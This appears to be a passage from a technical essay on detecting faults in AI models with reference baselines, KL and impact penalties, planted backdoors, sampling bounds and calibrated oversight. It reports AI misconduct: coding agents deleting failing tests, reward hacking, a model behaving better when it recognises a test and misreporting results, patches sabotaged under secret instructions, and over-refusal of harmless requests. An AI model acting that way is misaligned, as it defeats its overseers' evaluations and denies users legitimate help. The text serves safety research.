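*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines on 500 images and found that the best one depended on the attribution method, even with the same network and images. For integrated gradients, a blurred copy of the image scored 0.304 on a benchmark of explanation quality, the average colour 0.272 and an all-zero image 0.156. The average colour was best for a second method, and the all-zero image was best for the paper's own method.

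Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) propose a more principled baseline in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*. They place it on the network's decision boundary, where the network does not predict one class over another. This defines "neutral" exactly, but a boundary has many points, so they need a further rule to choose one for each input. Their experiments used synthetic data.

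A baseline can also get a clear meaning from training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that learns by filling in masked tokens, so the mask comes to represent "no information at this position". Models that only predict the next token have no such baseline, because they never learn to treat zeros or padding as missing information. However, a penalty needs a baseline that represents safe behaviour, and a mask only represents missing text.

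Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They want researchers to report the reference along with the result.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* uses two references and compares how good outcomes are, not how far behaviour has moved. The baseline value is the total reward, according to the designer's true preferences, that the designer can expect without deploying an agent. The orthogonal value is the expected reward from a course of events unrelated to those preferences. Formally, these events follow the simplest probability distribution, meaning the one with the shortest description, and are independent of the true reward. Performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

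V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

The paper illustrates this with the block-building game Minecraft. A very short program can describe a world of random blocks or one filled with air, but not a city that took someone a long time to build. An agent that brings performance down to the orthogonal value has in effect undone that work. The worst possible outcome would score lower still, such as a city of giant spiders for a designer who fears them. The paper doesn't use the worst case as its reference point because the usual concern is an agent with unrelated goals, not a malicious one. It also rejects the value of random actions as a reference point, because such actions would do little in Minecraft but could be disastrous elsewhere.

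In the paper's gridworld, the orthogonal value is 0 and the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 of the baseline value comes from the good state that people have already created, and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. An agent with an expected total of 6 does harm because its total is below the baseline, but that total is only 23% of the way down to the orthogonal value.

This scale separates how large a change is from how bad it is. A huge improvement raises the value, while a broken vase lowers it slightly. A single reference policy can't provide such a scale. The paper points out that under Laidlaw's definition of reward hacking, a policy slightly worse than the reference and one far worse both count as hacking. Deploying no agent also differs from deploying one that does nothing, because the driver of the moving car would have kept control without an agent.

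KL and impact penalties let designers avoid specifying the true reward, but both values are expectations of that reward. The paper averages over the designer's uncertainty about it, which is useful for theory but doesn't give developers a penalty they can compute. A designer who could calculate the true reward of every outcome could train on it directly.

Because the definition uses expected values, a rare catastrophe can also have little effect on the result. Suppose an agent in the gridworld brings the total down to 0 in one deployment in a thousand and matches the baseline in the rest. Its expected total is 7.792, so its performance is only 0.001-catastrophic. If it also does 1% better than the baseline in the other 999 deployments, its expected total is 7.87, and its performance isn't harmful at all under the definition. A designer whose true preferences accept that gamble would agree,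 but couldn't tell from the expected value alone that there was a gamble.

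## How to test whether a reference hides dangerous behaviour

Before training anything, a developer can start by setting the score in its formula to zero and listing the behaviour that remains possible.

- A KL penalty is zero when the new policy matches the base policy on the training prompts. The new policy can still do anything the base policy does there, and anything at all on other prompts.
- A loss-only impact penalty with an inaction baseline is zero when the agent can do at least as much as an inactive agent could. It can still disable its off switch.
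- The gap in preference training stays the same when both answers' log-ratios fall by the same amount. Both answers can still become as rare as training makes them.
- A difference between two average activations is zero for any feature with the same average in both datasets, however harmful.

The developer can then repeat the exercise with the score that ordinary harmless variation receives. This score was 0.006 nats for the chatbot that came to prefer "Sure" to "Certainly", and a chatbot that causes a disaster once in a thousand episodes could also score that low.

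This analysis takes almost no effort and covers whole classes of behaviour, including faults nobody has thought of yet. But the developer can't use it to determine whether a particular model has such a fault or whether training would find it.

### Planting a fault on purpose

The next step is to train a known fault into a model and see whether the score changes. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *AuditBench* to compare auditing tools. They used several training methods to produce 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

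| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A second model that wrote openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| A second model that set up prompts for the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second model that wrote plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

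The best tools involved trying many different prompts and reading the results, without comparing activations. Using the honesty vector, the difference between activations for honest and dishonest answers, made the investigator less successful.

The averages hide large differences between faults. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. Results also depended on how the researchers planted the fault. The text-continuation tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but did much worse on models trained on example conversations. A developer who plants every fault in the same way could therefore badly overestimate how well a detector works.

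A test with a planted fault also needs a control, because the training itself, not the fault, may change a score. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested ways of finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoored model, the researchers trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The best method compared the models' weights and ranked a word that named the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The controls also showed that two apparent successes were false. In one of them, a method ranked the trigger highly, but it ranked the trigger just as highly in a control that had no backdoor. Every method failed on some backdoor or on some model built to evade it.

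A method can find real differences between two models and still miss the fault. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two methods on a model that had learned to assume its user was female. Both found changes in the model's answers, but these were side effects of the fine-tuning, and neither method detected the assumption.

Most such studies plant the fault only in the model being tested. The backdoor tests, for instance, assume that the original model is benign, so they can't show what happens when the reference is contaminated. To test that, the developer has to plant the same fault in the reference too. The table includes this case for the coding agent, which deletes a failing test 10% of the time without the fault and 50% of the time with it.

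| Where the fault is | Base policy deletes | Trained policy deletes | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither policy | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Trained policy only | 10% | 50% | 0.511 |
| Both policies | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Base policy only | 50% | 10% | 0.368 |

The KL divergence is the same when the trained policy and the reference share a fault as when neither has one, and it penalises the only policy that corrected a fault by 0.368 nats. A test that puts the fault only in the trained policy would miss both problems and make the KL divergence look like a good detector.

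Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, as *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* acknowledges about its own test models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without removing the planted behaviour. Even then, a missed fault is more informative than a detected one, because a method that misses a crude planted fault will probably miss subtler ones, while one that finds it may still fail in practice.

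### Changing the reference

Planting a fault tests whether a method can detect it. To look for faults that are already there, a developer can score the same model against several references, such as an earlier checkpoint, a different dataset or another default action. For example, the faulty coding agent has zero divergence from an equally faulty base policy but nonzero divergence from a sound one. The developer can then read the answers where the scores disagree, though the disagreement doesn't show which reference is better.

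Agreement between references is much weaker evidence that they are free of a fault if they share an origin. Suppose each of three references has a 20% chance of containing a certain fault. The chance that all three contain it is 0.8% if they are independent, but 20% if they descend from one pretrained model and any such fault would come from that model.

Independent references are hard to find for the methods that need them most. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares models with identical architectures, and subtracting their activations makes sense only if both models use their coordinates in the same way. The two models are therefore usually versions of one model, and are likely to share faults. The reference in an impact penalty is easier to change, since a designer can replace "do nothing" with "follow the road" or "ask a person". The pessimistic imitator described earlier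 would be a more cautious reference for language models, but nobody has a practical version.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that corrects a reward function by asking people to compare the behaviour of the trained policy with that of a reference policy. If both policies share a fault, people's choices reveal little about it. When the two policies differ too little, an optional fallback automatically replaces them with the two that differ most among the policies that could still be optimal. Comparing this new pair can expose a shared fault, provided at least one of the new policies lacks it.

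### Counting harm without a reference

A developer can test without a reference by running the model and counting how often it does harm. The developer then has to define harm, which references were partly meant to avoid, but the definition only has to cover the behaviour in question.

The number of samples depends on the rate the developer wants to rule out. If harm occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 0.05, so

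n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Rate to rule out | Clean samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 |

To show with 95% confidence that a model gives harmful answers at less than a certain rate, testers need roughly three divided by that rate in samples, all of them harmless. For a rate of one in a thousand, that is about 3,000 samples. The requirement rises to about 4,700 if one sample is harmful, and to about 6,000 if the grader finds no harmful answers but would recognise only half of them. A widely used model that passes this test could still do a lot of harm. At a rate just under one in a thousand, a model that gives a million answers a day could give nearly a thousand harmful ones.

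The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. The coding agent described earlier deletes tests half the time when the prompt mentions a deadline, and never otherwise. If one prompt in a thousand mentions a deadline, the overall rate is one in 2,000, and a random sample of 3,000 prompts has a 22% chance of containing no deletion. Ten prompts that mention deadlines would have a 99.9% chance of revealing the fault. A developer should therefore test unusual conditions separately and report the worst result alongside the average, which here are 50% and 0.05%. The true worst rate could still be higher, because nobody can list every condition.

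Another way to find rare behaviour is to make it more frequent. Kocher and colleagues describe earlier work on logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for each token during text generation. In the example where training raised the probability of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in a thousand, doubling the difference would raise it to about a half if the model had only one alternative. The amplification needs careful tuning, because too much makes the text incoherent. The method also depends on a reference model, so if both models take the action once in a thousand times, there is no difference to amplify.

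### When the model recognises a test

Direct measurement can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in nearly all cases one pre-release model considered that it might be under evaluation.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, but peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a case where telling the model about the test did change it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the rates were 57% and 53%. Peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers only one task. But if Fable 5.2's roughly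 fivefold drop also held for a rarer harm, 3,000 clean tests that the model recognised as tests would only rule out rates above about one in 200 in ordinary use.

The same experiments show that a human reader can easily miss harm. When the graders first flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions to other tasks, peralice thought the graders were wrong. Closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

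### Adjusting the penalty after each mistake

Overman and Bayati combine a reference with direct measurement. Their method, calibrated collective oversight, generalises attainable utility preservation by replacing the auxiliary goals with any set of overseers that give scores. If qᵢ is overseer i's score and the default is an action that the designers consider safe, then

penalty(action) = Σ |qᵢ(action) − qᵢ(default)|

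After taking the action with the highest utility minus λ times this penalty, the system observes the loss, for instance 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and adjusts the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here α is the violation rate the designers will accept and η is the step size. With α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.95η and each safe action lowers it by 0.05η, so nineteen safe actions undo the effect of one violation.

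Let λ* be a weight at which the system always chooses the default, and λ₀ the starting weight. Overman and Bayati prove that after T actions

average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. The proof requires a harmless default, an observed loss after every action, and a positive penalty for every action except the default.

One test of the method used 300 real programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and the highest-effort patch had a 50% chance of being written under a secret instruction to add a security flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model then scored the patches, with the low-effort patch as the default.

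| Accepted violation rate | Flawed patches deployed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its target. In another test, the share of problems with a sabotaged patch rose from 20% to 80%. With a 5% target, 6.1% of deployed patches were then flawed, compared with 18.2% for an adaptive majority vote. But the method also reduced how many problems the agent solved. At the 5% target, the agent solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than it would have by always using the default. Much of this loss probably occurred because overseers couldn't distinguish sabotage from good work, since a perfect reviewer would have rejected only the sabotaged patches.

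The guarantee also depends on the overseers' scores. If every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the default, its penalty is zero and no value of λ can prevent it. Each violation still raises λ, which deters actions that the overseers scored differently from the default, including safe ones.

Small penalties weaken the guarantee but don't remove it. In the programming test, an action's utility could exceed the default's by at most 11/12. If the overseers give whole-number scores out of ten, the smallest penalty above zero is 0.1, so λ* could be as high as 9.2. With a 5% target, λ₀ = 0 and the test's step size of 0.3, the proof then guarantees a violation rate of at most 15.5% after 300 problems. The observed rate was 5.0%, well below this bound.

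The researchers could count every violation because they had planted the flaws themselves. If a checker in real use misses half of all violations, the method can hold the observed rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%.

Even the loss can contain a reference. In a second experiment, with text adventure games, the loss counted only violations beyond those of the least harmful action available. If every available action involves three violations, each has a loss of zero. This is fair to an agent with no good options, but it means the measured rate doesn't show how much harm the agent did.

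Overman and Bayati also changed the reference, choosing the default in four different ways. With a 10% target, the violation rate stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%. These similar rates are weak evidence that the defaults were equally good, because the method adjusts λ after known violations whatever the default is. Three of the four defaults also came from the same overseers' scores.

A method that adjusts to violations has to let some happen. After a long safe period, λ is low, and it rises again only after harm. This is reasonable for mistakes that developers can tolerate more than once. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

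### Inferring what a model learned to pursue

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for reward hacking by working backwards from the trained model to the reward. They use the same relation as DPO, in which an answer's log-ratio gives its reward, apart from the scale and a constant for each prompt.

1. For each prompt, the researchers take one answer from the trained model and four from the base model. They train a network to pick out the trained model's answer, and its score for an answer is the inferred reward.
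2. A sparse autoencoder splits the network's activations into features, each of which adds to or subtracts from the inferred reward.
3. The researchers flag features that contribute unusually much reward on 100 to 500 known examples of hacking.

The inferred reward agreed well with the real one, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89 across five reward models. To test detection, the researchers used the total contribution of the flagged features as a hacking score. A hacked answer scored higher than a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the kind of hacking, compared with 68% to 72% for the original proxy reward. This is good evidence that the method can find known kinds of hacking, but the researchers acknowledge that collecting the examples requires some idea of what the hacking looks like.

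The comparison can miss dangerous behaviour that the reference model already has. If training raises the coding agent's rate of deleting tests from 10% to 50%, deletion has a log-ratio of 1.61 and repair one of −0.59, so the inferred reward favours deletion. If both models delete tests half the time, both log-ratios are 0. The network can't distinguish the two models' answers, and it infers no reward for deleting tests. Beigi and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from their formula.

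Known examples of the hack can't fully fix this. Estimation error might give the relevant feature a small positive weight, and the method might then flag the feature. But removing such a small weight would hardly change the inferred reward, so training on the corrected reward would do little to discourage the hack.

The third step also has its own reference, a feature's average contribution over a broad set of answers. The method counts the feature as unusual only if its contribution on hacked examples differs from that average by more than two standard deviations. Suppose a feature contributes 1 to every hacked answer and 0 to every other. If a share q of the broad set is hacked, the difference is √((1 − q)/q) standard deviations. This is 3 when 10% of the answers are hacked but only 1 when half are. Once a fifth of the answers are hacked, the method no longer flags the feature, so it can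 miss a very common hack.

### Checking a model trained with a KL penalty

One of Beigi's comparisons shows how a developer could combine these tests. It examined excessive caution, in which a chat model refuses harmless requests. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.02 reduced the share of harmless prompts refused from 23.4% to 18.2%. The remaining refusals could come from a deviation that the penalty didn't measure, or from one that it measured but was too weak to prevent.

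Sorting answers into refusals and everything else gives the smallest KL divergence that the change in refusals could cause. This minimum depends on how often the base policy refused.

| Base policy refuses | Trained policy refuses | Smallest KL divergence | Penalty at a weight of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.2% | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 0.031 | 0.0006 |
| 18.2% | 18.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 18.2% | 0.036 | 0.0007 |

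In theory, the penalty doesn't affect refusals the base policy already makes. It is also slightly larger for a policy that improved from 30% than for one that worsened from 10%, so its size doesn't show whether refusals rose or fell.

To check the measurement, the developer could train a copy of the base policy to refuse harmless prompts more often, along with a control trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The copy should diverge from the base policy more than the control does. If the developer then uses the copy as its own reference, the divergence will be zero even though the copy still refuses too often.

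The developer could also use a checkpoint from before the model learned to refuse anything. The checkpoint's total divergence from the trained model would include every other effect of chat training, so it is more useful to compare only refusal rates. If the checkpoint and the base policy both refuse often, they may agree only because they share a fault.

The direct count needs enough prompts to distinguish a real difference from chance. With 1,000 harmless prompts per model, the 5.2-point difference between 23.4% and 18.2% has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The penalty also lowered appropriate refusals of harmful requests from 89.8% to 88.2%. With 1,000 prompts per model, this 1.6-point fall has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so it could be due to chance.

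An average refusal rate of 18.2% can also hide a group of users who get no help. If 5% of the harmless prompts are medical questions and the model refuses every one, it refuses only 13.9% of the rest. The developer should report the refusal rate for medical questions separately.

Finally, the developer should give the same harmless prompts to the base policy. If it refuses about 2% of them, training added most of the refusals and the reward outweighed the penalty, so a heavier penalty could help. If it refuses about 18%, a heavier penalty would hold the model at that rate, and the developer needs a base policy that refuses less.
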